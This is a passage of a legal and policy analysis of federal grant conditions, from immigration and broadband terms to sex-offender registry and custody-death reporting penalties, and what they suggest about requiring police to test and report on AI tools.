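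On September 28 a federal judge ruled that the administration could not use antiterrorism grants to force voting changes on states, writing that FEMA had no authority to "extract unfunded reforms" in exchange for them (Knutson, 2026, *Judge strikes down Trump's bid to cut states' anti-terror funds*). The election terms come closest of all these cases to an AI rule, because they too required states to test and audit a technology that they run themselves. FEMA lacked the power to demand election audits even though many people who dislike the immigration terms think the audits are a good idea.

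### Ending a grant when priorities change

An agency that can't add a condition might try to cancel the grant instead. The Uniform Guidance lets agencies end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". An agency that made AI safety a priority could threaten to use this clause against a city that ran untested software, even if the award never mentioned testing. In July 2026 a federal judge blocked OMB from using the clause to cut states' grants retroactively (Rowe 2026, *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states*).

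The administration wants to broaden this power. In August 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revise the Uniform Guidance so that agencies could end discretionary grants for their own convenience, including when an award no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest. OMB proposed the revision in 2026 (docket OMB-2026-0034). FEMA's 2026 terms already contained a "national interest" clause, which the states are challenging in their July lawsuit.

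A wider termination clause would make an AI testing rule less secure. An administration could use the clause against departments that refuse to test, but a later one could use it to end the grants that pay for testing. OMB also can't use guidance to give an agency a power that Congress withheld, so a new clause would not fix the lack of authority that defeated the JAG terms.

### The Model Cities Initiative

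The Justice Department has more freedom with the Model Cities Initiative, a competitive program of nearly $300 million for larger cities. The money comes from Congress's 2025 tax and spending law. The department expects to choose two to four cities, so each could get $75 million to $150 million. Even the smaller sum is more than 900 times the average local JAG award. Cities had until September 1, 2026 to apply.

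The Justice Department's Model Cities program encourages cities to adopt drones and AI. It also supports license-plate readers and body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *US DoJ 'Model Cities' initiative links policing technology to federal enforcement priorities*. Its immigration terms are detailed. The department will not fund any activity that hinders immigration enforcement, such as denying federal agents access or failing to give them the notice they request, and applicants must make certifications about sharing immigration information. But when the department announced the program in June, it had not yet published full requirements for the technology's audits, data retention, privacy or transparency, so cities did not know whether they would have to test the AI they bought.

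The department also changed how it picks winners. Agency leaders review the applications and invite finalists to present their plans. Amy Solomon, who used to run the department's Office of Justice Programs, told NPR that the grants seemed to bypass the usual competitive peer review (Michigan Public, *The Justice Department is linking public safety money to immigration enforcement*, 2026). Peer reviewers sometimes include outside experts, and without them the panel might have nobody who could judge a city's careful plan for testing its software.

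The department defends the link to immigration as a matter of public safety. It told NPR that it was "ludicrous" to suggest the two are unrelated, and that immigration officers had arrested hundreds of thousands of criminals. DHS said that where local police refuse to help, federal officers need a more visible presence. NPR noted that more than 70 percent of recent immigration detainees had no criminal convictions.

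A separate set of community policing grants, worth about $700 million, has a milder condition. Cities that cooperate on immigration get "priority consideration", but others can still apply. The department used similar preferences under earlier presidents. Under President Obama it gave extra weight to agencies that wanted to build trust with their communities, and under President Biden it favored community approaches to preventing violence.

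### What the Justice Department could require of police AI

JAG is the hardest place to add a testing rule, because Congress fixed the formula and left the department little choice about who gets the money. The Second Circuit's reading of "applicable" laws would not help much. It lets the Attorney General choose which existing laws an applicant must certify compliance with, but OMB's testing requirements for high-impact AI exempt grants, so the department would have to write a new duty. The Second Circuit did uphold two duties the department wrote, on jail access and release notice, because it found support for them in the statute's clauses on coordination and reporting. The First, Third and Seventh Circuits rejected both. A duty to test software is also harder to describe as coordination with another agency than a duty to let federal agents into a jail.

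| Rule the department might add without a new statute | Authority it could cite | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Report the test results of any AI bought with JAG money | The JAG statute's reporting clause | Good |
| Spend no JAG money on untested AI | Its general power to administer the grant | Uncertain |
| Test all police AI, whoever paid for it | None that clearly fits | Poor |
| Prefer applicants that test, in discretionary grants | Its power to choose winners | Good, if it explains why |

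The most promising part of the JAG statute is its reporting clause, which makes applicants promise to keep and report whatever "programmatic and financial" information the Attorney General reasonably requires. The Philadelphia appeals court took this to mean information about the federal money and the programs it supports. That would include a face-matching system bought with the grant, so the Justice Department could probably ask who had tested the system and how often it had misidentified people. But the department that bought it could truthfully report that nobody had tested it and still keep the money.

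A ban on buying untested AI goes further. The department already places similar restrictions on drones and facial recognition, but the immigration cases did not decide whether it could create new ones for AI. Such a ban would be easier to defend than the immigration terms because it concerns what the grant buys.

The department could use civil rights law to reach software that a city bought with its own money. The ban on race discrimination in federally funded programs applies to grant recipients because they receive federal money, so it counts as an "applicable" law under either reading. The department might require error rates by race as evidence of compliance. But the ban does not mention testing, and a city could object, as San Francisco and the others did in 2025, that the department was enforcing its own interpretation of the law.

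Whichever rule it chose, the department would have to give reasons that could survive review under the APA. DHS lost partly because it put the same terms on every grant without explaining them. For AI, the department could point to wrongful arrests that followed mistaken facial recognition matches, limit the rule to grants that pay for such tools, and show that it had considered what testing would cost a town with an $81,000 award. It could also let the grant cover testing, which would make a judge less likely to call the rule an unfunded reform.

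The department has more room with discretionary grants. It could give priority to police departments that publish independent evaluations, as it has done for community trust and now does for immigration. It could do more in the Model Cities program, because those awards will be cooperative agreements, which give it "substantial involvement" in the work. But such a preference lasts only while officials support it. The Biden administration removed the first set of JAG immigration terms, and the second Trump administration brought similar ones back.

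The Justice Department would need authority for the penalty too. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule to enforce laws protecting health workers who refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in abortions. Congress had passed those laws, but HHS claimed the power to cut off all of a violator's health funding, including Medicaid. Three federal trial courts struck the rule down. One held that an agency may not withhold money "in a manner, or to an extent," that Congress has not authorized. If the Justice Department threatened a city's other grants because its police ran one untested system, the city could make the same argument.

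## Broadband money and state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 President Trump told the Commerce Department to deny broadband grants to states whose AI laws his administration considered "onerous". Unlike a testing condition, which would push states to regulate AI, this one aimed to stop them. It raised the same question on which the immigration terms failed, whether an agency may attach a condition that Congress never wrote. Far more money was at stake than in the police grants, but by the autumn of 2026 the administration had not issued the condition.

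### The program and its leftover $21 billion

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in the 2021 infrastructure law and authorized $42.45 billion for it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program. *Grants for broadband deployment*, the statute in the U.S. Code, makes BEAD a formula grant and gives each state at least $100 million. NTIA divides a tenth of the total by each state's number of unserved homes and businesses in areas that are expensive to reach, and the rest by its share of all unserved locations. A location is unserved if it lacks reliable service at 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads.

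A state can draw on its allocation only after NTIA approves its plans. The statute allows spending on new networks, connections for institutions such as schools and libraries, mapping, wiring in apartment buildings, and programs that help people get online. It also allows "any use" that NTIA finds necessary to the program's goals. Officials call money for anything other than building networks "non-deployment" funds.

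In June 2025 NTIA rewrote the BEAD rules in what it called the "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms. According to *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026), NTIA dropped the Biden administration's preference for fiber-optic cable, along with its labor and climate requirements. It voided the final plans it had already approved for Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada, and made every state rerun its bidding on better terms for satellite and fixed wireless companies. It also withdrew approval for non-deployment projects such as digital literacy classes.

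The new plans cost much less. According to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), as of September 2026 states expected to reach about 3.79 million locations for $18.2 billion, or roughly $4,800 each. That left about $21 billion.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later found that NTIA had broken the law by not sending the June changes to Congress, which can reject an agency's rules. Route Fifty's *BEAD changes broke the law, federal watchdog finds* reports that the office considered the changes a rule because they substantially affected the rights and obligations of people outside the agency. A notice that made some states ineligible because of their AI laws would probably be a rule for the same reason.

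### Congress declines to make the trade

Republicans in Congress had already tried to use BEAD against state AI laws in June 2025, when they put a pause on state AI regulation into that year's large tax and spending bill. The final Senate drafts offered $500 million in new BEAD money, and only states that accepted a share of it would put their BEAD funding at risk by regulating AI (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI). The last version also tried to exempt state laws on children's online safety.

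On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill. If the pause had passed, states would have had a hard time challenging it, because Congress would have written the condition itself and a state could have avoided it by turning down the new money. That is close to the kind of offer Roberts approved in *NFIB*.

Three weeks later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which took a narrower approach. It recommended that agencies with discretionary funding for AI consider a state's AI rules when they make awards, and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. That would be easier to defend than a ban on broadband money, because the agency already chooses who receives the grants and the state law might affect the funded project.

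### The order of December 11, 2025

The administration went further in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. It had to include at least the laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may force developers or users of AI to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

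Section 5(a) gave NTIA the same 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to issue a policy notice on the leftover BEAD money. The notice had to make states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Because of that phrase, NTIA could comply with the order without excluding any state if its lawyers concluded that the BEAD statute allows no such exclusion.

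Section 5(b) directed every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could bar recipient states from enacting AI laws that conflict with the order. A state that already had such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the grant. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants. He expects most of those grants to be safe because Congress did not create them with AI laws in mind. However, the order set no deadline for the review. Section 5(b) does not cover Byrne JAG, which is a formula grant.

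The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". A draft that leaked in November had also criticized California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest AI developers to write safety protocols. After the final version dropped that passage, Bullock, a lawyer who had studied both texts, lowered his estimate of whether California's law would be a target from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". State legislators probably faced at least as much uncertainty about their own laws.

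A law requiring police to test their AI could also end up on the list. Under Section 8, the President's advisers must draft legislation overriding state AI laws, but the draft must exempt laws on child safety and on "State government procurement and use of AI", a category that includes police testing laws. Bullock points out that the child-safety exception applies only to the draft legislation, not to the grant provisions. The same is true of the exception for government use.

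### Whether the statute allows it

The order cites 47 U.S.C. 1702(e) and (f) as its authority. Under subsection (e), NTIA approves a state's plan if "the use of funds proposed" complies with subsection (f), is in the public interest and "effectuates the purposes" of the law. The order outlines the administration's theory, which it has not had to defend in court. Under that theory, AI applications depend on fast networks and give people a reason to buy service. If conflicting state laws hold back those applications, the networks that BEAD pays for are worth less, so NTIA may consider the laws when it judges a plan. The catch-all in subsection (f) and NTIA's power to issue guidance could also support the administration's position.

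McGrail, who works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and used to advise a deputy secretary of commerce, thinks the states have the better argument. Subsection (e) concerns the proposed use of the money, and a state that wants to spend its savings on laptops for poor families is proposing the same use whether or not it regulates chatbots. Congress also fixed each state's share by formula, and NTIA would override that formula if it denied a state its share over an unrelated law. McGrail adds that the administration's theory has no obvious limit, since NTIA could also punish states for restricting cryptocurrency, which needs fast networks too.

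Under the statute, if a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA "shall reallocate" the rest to other states according to the formula. The administration might argue that the leftover pool now sits outside the formula, but NTIA created that pool with its own rule changes. The statute's reasons for taking back awarded money include waste, fraud and poor performance, but not a state's AI laws.

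If the text is ambiguous, two interpretive rules favor the states. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. McGrail concedes that courts have mostly applied this doctrine to regulation, not grants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also counted Congress's repeated refusals to enact a similar program against the agency, so the 99 to 1 vote could matter here. The second rule requires Congress to give states clear notice of the conditions on a grant. The BEAD statute never mentions AI, and a state official who read it in 2021 could not have known that an AI law might cost the state money.

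Whether the condition is related to the grant is a closer question. McGrail expects that a judge who accepts, on the statutory question, that AI laws affect the purposes of BEAD will also accept that the condition relates to the grant. Bullock finds the connection "hard to take seriously", because he can't see how a transparency rule for AI companies would stop anyone from laying cable. The order's argument concerns demand for the network, so it is more plausible than he suggests, but it still needs evidence that state AI laws reduce subscriptions. The link between drinking ages and road safety in *Dole* was much more direct.

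The states' coercion argument looks weaker. McGrail calculates that the states with the most to lose would forgo about 2 to 3 percent of a year's spending. West Virginia would forgo about $570 million, or 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. That is a large sum for a small state, but it is a one-time loss and well short of the 10 percent at stake in *NFIB*. Bullock still thinks the condition is arguably coercive, and Judge McConnell found the transportation terms coercive. States could add that NTIA allocated the money in 2023, long before anyone mentioned AI laws, so the condition was a new kind of requirement on money they already had plans for.

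### Holding the money back

The administration may also lack the power to hold the money back. The statute requires NTIA to commit all of the appropriated funds "in an expedient manner" after it opens the program. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president delay or withhold appropriated money only within limits, and requires notice to Congress. NTIA can answer that "expedient" sets no date and that it is still reviewing how to spend the money well, but that answer gets weaker the longer the review lasts.

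Getting a court to rule on any of this would be harder than in the immigration cases. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions under the BEAD statute from the APA, so states probably couldn't win by showing that NTIA gave poor reasons, as they did against DHS. Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., may review these decisions, so states couldn't choose the federal court in Rhode Island. The D.C. court must uphold the decisions unless it finds corruption, fraud, bias or misconduct.

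States could argue that an action beyond NTIA's powers is not a decision "made under this section." McGrail notes that the Supreme Court recently described that exception as narrow, in *NRC v. Texas*. Courts are more reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so the states' safest course may be to argue clear notice under the Spending Clause. That argument depends on almost the same question as the statutory one, whether Congress gave NTIA this power. The states' arguments are strong, but it is much less certain that a judge will hear them than it was for the police and transportation grants.

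### What NTIA did in 2026

Shortly before the order, NTIA administrator Arielle Roth said the agency was assuming states would get to use their savings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. On March 6, 2026, five days before the deadline, she announced that the guidance would be late. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that she wanted time to review the many comments and hear from state broadband officials again.

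At a House hearing on June 30, Roth promised guidance "this summer" but said there was "no final decision" on the AI notice. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) also quotes her as saying the notice would "comply with the law". Representative Doris Matsui of California, who has co-sponsored a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

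The September 3 notice covered only part of the money. It told states to run another round of bidding for homes and businesses that still lacked service and had not been eligible the year before. Broadband Breakfast described the notice's rules on eligible locations and bidding but mentioned no condition on state AI laws. The order excludes states only from non-deployment funds, so the ban arguably does not cover a new round of construction.

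An NTIA spokesperson said the agency would not issue guidance on other uses until it knew what the new round would cost. The notice allows up to 97 days for settling the locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's review, so the process could run into June 2027. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for everything else, so the amount NTIA could threaten to withhold over AI laws is shrinking.

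At the end of September, states were still waiting for guidance on non-deployment funds. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for it. There has been no public sign of a Commerce Department list of onerous state AI laws, or of a state losing broadband money because of such a law.

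### States kept legislating

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState published by S&P Global. The order did not reverse the trend. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that lawmakers, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills that year than in 2025 (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). A growing number of Republican-led and Democratic-led states were restricting how chatbots deal with children. The White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from anyone.

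Illinois went the furthest toward outside testing when its legislature voted almost unanimously to make developers of the most advanced models hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The sponsor, state Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Illinois had more reason than most states to worry, because at the end of June it and California were the only states whose main BEAD plans NTIA had not approved. A California congresswoman asked Roth whether the administration was holding her state to a different standard, and Roth denied it.

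These figures can't show how many bills the order prevented. If a legislator dropped an idea for fear of losing her state's broadband money, a count of introduced bills would miss it. Lawmakers had already backed away from broader proposals, such as holding developers responsible for biased systems, after governors vetoed or otherwise blocked them as too hard on the industry.

A Republican's bill on advanced AI died in the Utah Senate after the administration sent a letter, according to a note in Broadband Breakfast's *California Opens BEAD Funding Window to ISPs*. This fits a prediction Bullock quotes from the 2025 fight, that small conservative states with large rural populations would need the money while California and New York could afford to refuse it. But a letter from a president of the same party could have stopped the bill even if no grant money had been at stake.

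### Price rules and net neutrality

Some of NTIA's other demands under the same program were much more specific, so they are a better test of whether threats to BEAD money work.

Providers that build networks with BEAD money must offer a low-cost plan, which the statute requires each state to define, subject to NTIA's approval. The statute also forbids NTIA to regulate broadband rates. According to Ars Technica's *Trump admin warns states*, NTIA maintained that states could not set the plan's price either, and that providers would choose it. The statutory ban applies to NTIA, so it is doubtful support for a rule against state price caps.

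In 2025 California Assemblymember Tasha Boerner sponsored a bill to make internet providers offer low-income households a $15 monthly plan. New York already had a similar law, and the Supreme Court had refused to hear the industry's challenge to it. Ars Technica's *California backs down to Trump admin* reports that Boerner learned on a call with NTIA that "explicit or implicit rate regulation would disqualify a state for access". California's share of the federal broadband money was about $1.86 billion, and Boerner dropped the bill.

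The money may not have been her only reason. NTIA officials also told her that providers could exempt themselves from the law by applying for BEAD funds. If that was right, the law would have done little even if California had been willing to give up the grant.

NTIA then turned to net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. It announced that a state must exempt companies in the BEAD program from such laws throughout the state, even in places BEAD doesn't fund (Broadband Breakfast's *California BEAD Plan Delayed Again*). This was fully a policy condition, because a company that won a grant to connect one valley could also be exempt from the law in Los Angeles.

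California accepted the money, by then $1.4 billion, although consumer advocates and telecom lawyers had urged it to refuse. They feared that the terms would in effect cancel its net neutrality law, as Neenan (2026) reported on November 3 in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. California made clear that it hoped to keep enforcing both that law and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their area who asks. The California Public Utilities Commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that the administration gave the letter little weight.

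The letter lets California argue later that the terms are vague. If they are, *Pennhurst* suggests that a court should not hold the state to the federal reading. But California knew that reading when it accepted, which makes it harder to claim surprise. If the state enforces its net neutrality law against a BEAD provider, NTIA might try to take the money back, and a court would have to decide what the state had agreed to, much as one did for San Francisco over Section 1373.

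| State policy | What the administration demanded | Money at risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband price caps | No state-set prices for low-cost plans | The state's BEAD award | A California lawmaker dropped her bill |
| Net neutrality | Exempt BEAD providers across the whole state | The state's BEAD award | California took $1.4 billion and disputed the terms |
| "Onerous" AI laws | Not yet defined | Leftover non-deployment funds | States introduced more AI bills than the year before |

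The most effective demand was precise. NTIA made it directly to the bill's sponsor, and it put the state's main construction money at risk. But California is only one state, and its AI law was already in force when the AI deadline passed, which made it harder to undo than a bill.

### What a state can do while it waits

A legislature considering an AI bill in 2026 had to guess whether the Commerce Department would call the bill onerous, whether an exclusion from funding would survive in court, and how much money would be left. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, told Fierce Network that states would probably press the administration to define "onerous", but that some might not fight, to get their money sooner.

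While NTIA delays, a state can't amend its law to meet a definition that doesn't exist. It would also struggle to sue, because the BEAD statute provides for review of a "decision" and Roth had told Congress that no decision had been made. Bullock warned in 2025 that the prospect of waiting years for the money might discourage some states from passing AI laws, even if they would eventually win. By not issuing the notice, NTIA can maintain that threat without a judge reviewing its legal theory.

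But the delay also weakened the threat, because states with no AI laws were waiting for the same money. South Dakota kept its highway funds once it raised its drinking age, but a state that gave up an AI bill in early 2026 got nothing for it, and its broadband office still couldn't plan digital literacy classes. That probably helps explain why Republican senators joined the complaint.

It is unclear how much of the delay had to do with AI. NTIA gave other reasons, including the volume of comments and the cost of the new bidding round, and the agency may just have been slow. The delay affected states whatever the motive, but anyone using it as evidence about deliberate pressure needs to know why it happened.

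## Sex-offender registries and deaths in custody: penalties that did not bring compliance

Congress attached two penalties to Byrne JAG by statute, so states could not object that an agency had invented them, as they did with the immigration terms. Under the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006 (SORNA), a state loses 10 percent of part of its grant if its registry falls short of federal standards. Under the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2013, the Attorney General may withhold up to 10 percent from a state that does not report deaths in its jails and prisons or during arrests. Twenty years after SORNA passed, 32 states still do not meet its standards. The custody-death law made federal data on those deaths worse.

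### The registry standards

A Justice Department unit known as the SMART Office (Sentencing, Monitoring, Apprehending, Registering, and Tracking) decides whether each state complies with SORNA by checking its laws and procedures in ten areas. According to the office's *State and Territory Implementation Progress Check* (2025), a state must, among other things, register people for certain juvenile offenses, apply the rules retroactively, and sort offenders into tiers that determine how long they stay registered and how often they report. It must also email residents when an offender moves into their area and collect 21 days' notice of any international travel.

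States had until July 2009 to comply, with two possible one-year extensions, according to *State Implementation of the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act*. The department first took money from states in fiscal 2012. By June 2014, 17 states had complied, according to the SMART Office's *SORNA Substantial Implementation Update* (2014). The office now counts 18, along with four territories and 137 tribes, a net gain of one state after twelve more years of penalties. The drinking-age law brought every state into compliance within four years.

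Political leanings don't explain which states complied. The 18 states listed in the SMART Office's *Substantially Implemented* include South Dakota and Wyoming, which held out against the drinking age of 21 until 1988, but not Texas or New York.

The count of compliant states understates what states have done, because it excludes states that miss only one or two standards along with those that have ignored them all. The SMART Office reports that every state has made some progress. It is hard to tell how much of that progress the penalty caused.

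### What 10 percent comes to

The 10 percent penalty applies to only part of a state's JAG allocation. According to the SMART Office's *Byrne JAG Grant Reductions Under SORNA*, it applies only to the state government's share and does not reduce direct awards to cities and counties. The department first subtracts the money that the state must pass on to local governments, then takes 10 percent of what remains.

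Texas, for example, keeps about $7.3 million of its fiscal 2026 award after passing on the local share, so the penalty is about $730,000 a year. If meeting the standards cost Texas $10 million once, a round number chosen only for illustration, the penalties would take nearly 14 years to exceed that cost. If the new duties also cost more than $730,000 a year, for instance because police had to check in person on more offenders more often, refusing would always be cheaper.

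In *Death in Custody Reporting Act* (2023), Nathan James of the Congressional Research Service describes a general criticism of JAG penalties, that the grants are generally too small to change what governments do, especially where compliance costs more than the penalty. Some states probably have objections that a larger penalty would not overcome. A legislature may not want to put juveniles on a registry, and a state court may not allow new duties for people sentenced years earlier.

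The department may return withheld funds to the state that lost them, if the state spends them only on meeting the standards, or give them to states that comply. To get its money back, a state must send the SMART Office a plan and a timeline. In March 2026 the Bureau of Justice Assistance offered $3,881,374 to 21 states and Puerto Rico on these terms in *BJA FY25 Invited to Apply*. North Dakota could get $29,433 and California $841,732, which is about 2.4 percent of the $34.8 million that California and its localities receive from JAG in a year.

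For these 21 states the penalty works more like an earmark. The state's grant office must give the money to the agency responsible for the registry, so the state government as a whole loses only the freedom to spend it on something else. A state can ask for the money again the next year if it can describe another project that would bring it closer to the standards. The other 11 states that fall short, including Texas and New York, are not on the list because they either didn't ask for their money or didn't get the department's approval.

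### Substantial implementation

Congress penalizes only states that fail to "substantially implement" the registry standards. According to the SMART Office's *Substantial Implementation of SORNA*, the office asks whether each departure from the standards would "substantially disserve" the purpose of the requirement. If not, the state can still pass. But the office can't approve a state that drops a whole category of requirements or uses a basically different system.

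The looser test lets states run their registries somewhat differently, so the 18 compliant states may not have identical registries. It is also more complicated than the drinking-age law, because someone has to judge each departure and a state can't be sure it will pass until the SMART Office has reviewed it. The office therefore encourages states to send it draft laws early.

By June 2014 the SMART Office had reviewed complete submissions from 39 states and territories and approved only 20. A state that loses money has therefore not necessarily refused to comply. A rule that police must "substantially" test their AI would need a similar office to judge compliance.

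### From a county jail to Washington

The custody-death law requires much less of states. They must report who died, when and where, which agency was holding or arresting the person, and, briefly, how the person died. Congress first passed such a law in 2000. It expired in 2006, and the current version became law in December 2014.

Under the first law, the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, collected the reports itself. Each year it wrote to about 2,800 local jail systems and to the state prison systems. On average, 98 percent of the jails and all of the prison systems responded, according to the Attorney General's September 2022 report, *Department of Justice Implementation of the Death in Custody Reporting Act*. The Bureau kept collecting reports after the law expired, although nobody could lose money for not responding.

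The new penalty ended this arrangement. Federal law allows the Bureau of Justice Statistics to use its data only for statistics and research. In 2016 the department concluded that the Bureau could not collect reports that might also be used to cut a state's grant, and it gave the task to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which runs JAG. The department also concluded that the Paperwork Reduction Act prevented it from asking jails for the same information twice.

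Since October 2019, reporting a death has required more steps. A jail, prison or police department tells the state agency that manages JAG money, which enters the death in an online federal system within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If nobody died, the state agency affirms that. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Death in Custody Reporting Act (DCRA) Data Collection* explains that the agency may enter "unknown" for some details.

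A state's grant office has to collect data on deaths in custody from police forces, sheriffs, other jail operators, the prison department and private prison companies, according to *How States Are and Aren't Collecting Death in Custody Data* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Most states have no law requiring local agencies to tell the state about a death. Of the 27 state grant offices that answered a survey, two-thirds said their lack of leverage over local agencies was a problem, and just over half said that fewer than half of the agencies in their state took part in the data collection.

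### The missing deaths

The old and new systems overlapped for the last three months of 2019, so it is possible to compare them directly:

| Place of death | Reported directly to the statistics bureau | Reported through the states | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local jails | 301 | 117 | 39% |
| State prisons | 945 | 627 | 66% |
| Total | 1,246 | 744 | 60% |

About four-fifths of the shortfall of 502 deaths came from states that left out whole categories. James notes that six states had not accepted their JAG awards by September 2020 and so did not have to report. Those states had told the statistics bureau about 169 deaths. Eleven other states reported no prison deaths, although the bureau knew of 152 there. Twelve states and the District of Columbia reported no jail deaths, although the bureau knew of 87.

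The reporting failures are only partly due to the penalty. Between 2003 and 2014, the statistics bureau relied on a coordinator in each state to find deaths during arrests. That program carried no JAG penalty, yet it missed about half of the deaths caused by police force. Both programs are weak because a state office has to learn about deaths in other agencies' custody. For prisons and jails, the new law replaced an effective direct survey with this method, which had already failed for arrests.

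The Justice Department blames the wording of the 2013 law for its moving data collection out of the statistics bureau, but some critics say the move was the department's own choice. POGO argued that Congress had also tied the 2000 law to grants, which never stopped the bureau from collecting data. James finds a difference between the laws that might explain the department's reading. Under the 2000 law a state only had to promise to follow the reporting guidelines, while under the 2013 law the department must use the data to decide whether a state has complied. A Senate subcommittee also faulted the department for moving the work without giving the new office the resources and methods it needed.

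In September 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the states' reports for fiscal 2021 with public records. GAO's *Deaths in Custody* identified nearly 1,000 deaths that states potentially should have reported but did not, and found that 70 percent of the records they did send lacked at least one required detail. The Senate subcommittee reported at least 990 uncounted deaths, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *DOJ Undercounted Almost 1,000 Prison, Arrest Deaths, Probe Finds*. Of these, 341 were prison deaths disclosed on states' own websites, and 649 were arrest-related deaths listed in a nonprofit's database. The two totals probably describe the same deaths, because GAO also used government websites and a public database of police killings. Neither part of the Senate total covers local jails, so the real number is probably higher.

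### A penalty nobody has paid

*Sec. 60105* of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General decide the size of the cut, up to 10 percent. By September 2022 no Attorney General had imposed one. The department worried that a cut would punish a state whose sheriffs had not reported, even if the state had tried hard to get their reports. The state would then have less money for improving its reporting and for the local agencies that had complied, while a jail that received no JAG money would lose nothing.

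The department has since made its rules much more specific. Since fiscal 2023, each state's JAG application has had to include a plan for collecting the reports. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's compliance guidelines, *Death in Custody Reporting Act* (2023), describe an annual compliance decision on each state. The Bureau searches public sources for deaths, sends the state a list, and expects it to report more than 75 percent of those that qualify. At least 75 percent of the state's records must also be complete. If a state falls short, the Bureau can freeze its grant, and the department can cut a future award by up to 10 percent.

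GAO considers its recommendation met, but a state can still pass the first threshold of the checks by confirming deaths that the Bureau has already found. The Bureau's two named sources cover killings by police, and James knew of nothing comparable for deaths in jail. The Bureau has begun to publish totals, but only for the whole country, so the public can't tell from them which states leave deaths out.

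Reporting had improved only slightly before the new rules. States reported 42 percent of the arrest-related deaths in the public databases for fiscal 2022, compared with 36 percent of those in the larger database a year earlier. The department doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under the 2023 rules, and the National Criminal Justice Association's *Byrne JAG Penalty Bills* lists the penalty as never used.

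In 2022 the department asked Congress to let the statistics bureau collect the data again. It also wanted to replace the discretionary cut with a mandatory rule barring states from passing JAG money to any agency that had not certified that it would report accurately. James suggested a bonus for states that pass laws requiring local agencies to report.

### Four ways a state can respond

The two laws produced four kinds of outcome, which look very different from Washington:

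| Outcome | Registry standards | Custody deaths | What federal officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 18 states pass | 13 states reported at least 70% of known arrest-related deaths in fiscal 2021 | Laws or records they can check |
| Open refusal at a price | Some states accept the yearly loss | No clear case | A known gap and a known cost |
| Compliance on paper | Harder, because an office reviews laws and procedures | States report zero deaths or enter "unknown" | A completed form |
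| Silence | Rare | Jails and police never tell the state | Nothing |

Open refusal is the easiest failure to deal with, because Congress can see which states lack an approved registry and decide whether to increase the penalty. In the custody-death program, the department can't even count the local agencies that fail to report.

A state can also comply on paper when its police departments fail to report deaths. In fiscal 2021, 18 states reported that nobody had died during an arrest, although public databases listed such deaths in all 18. State officials may have reported zero honestly because no police department had told them of a death, and their reports would still have been on time and met the requirement to file.

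### Reporting AI incidents and listing AI tools

The main risk of a rule requiring police to report AI incidents is that they would not report them. A death leaves a body, usually a medical examiner's record, and often a news story. When the statistics bureau tested a new method for counting arrest-related deaths in 2015 and 2016, it found 89 percent of them through the media. If a face-matching system picks out the wrong man and a detective drops the lead after an hour's questioning, there may be no record outside the department, and the man may never learn why the police came to his door. Federal officials would then have nothing to check a report of zero incidents against.

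Police might also fear how the reports would be used. In 2016 a task force of state and local police agencies rejected a proposal to collect use-of-force and arrest-related death data together, partly because members worried the Justice Department would "punish" agencies that had deaths to report. A department that admits its software led to a wrongful arrest has a similar worry and may also expect a lawsuit.

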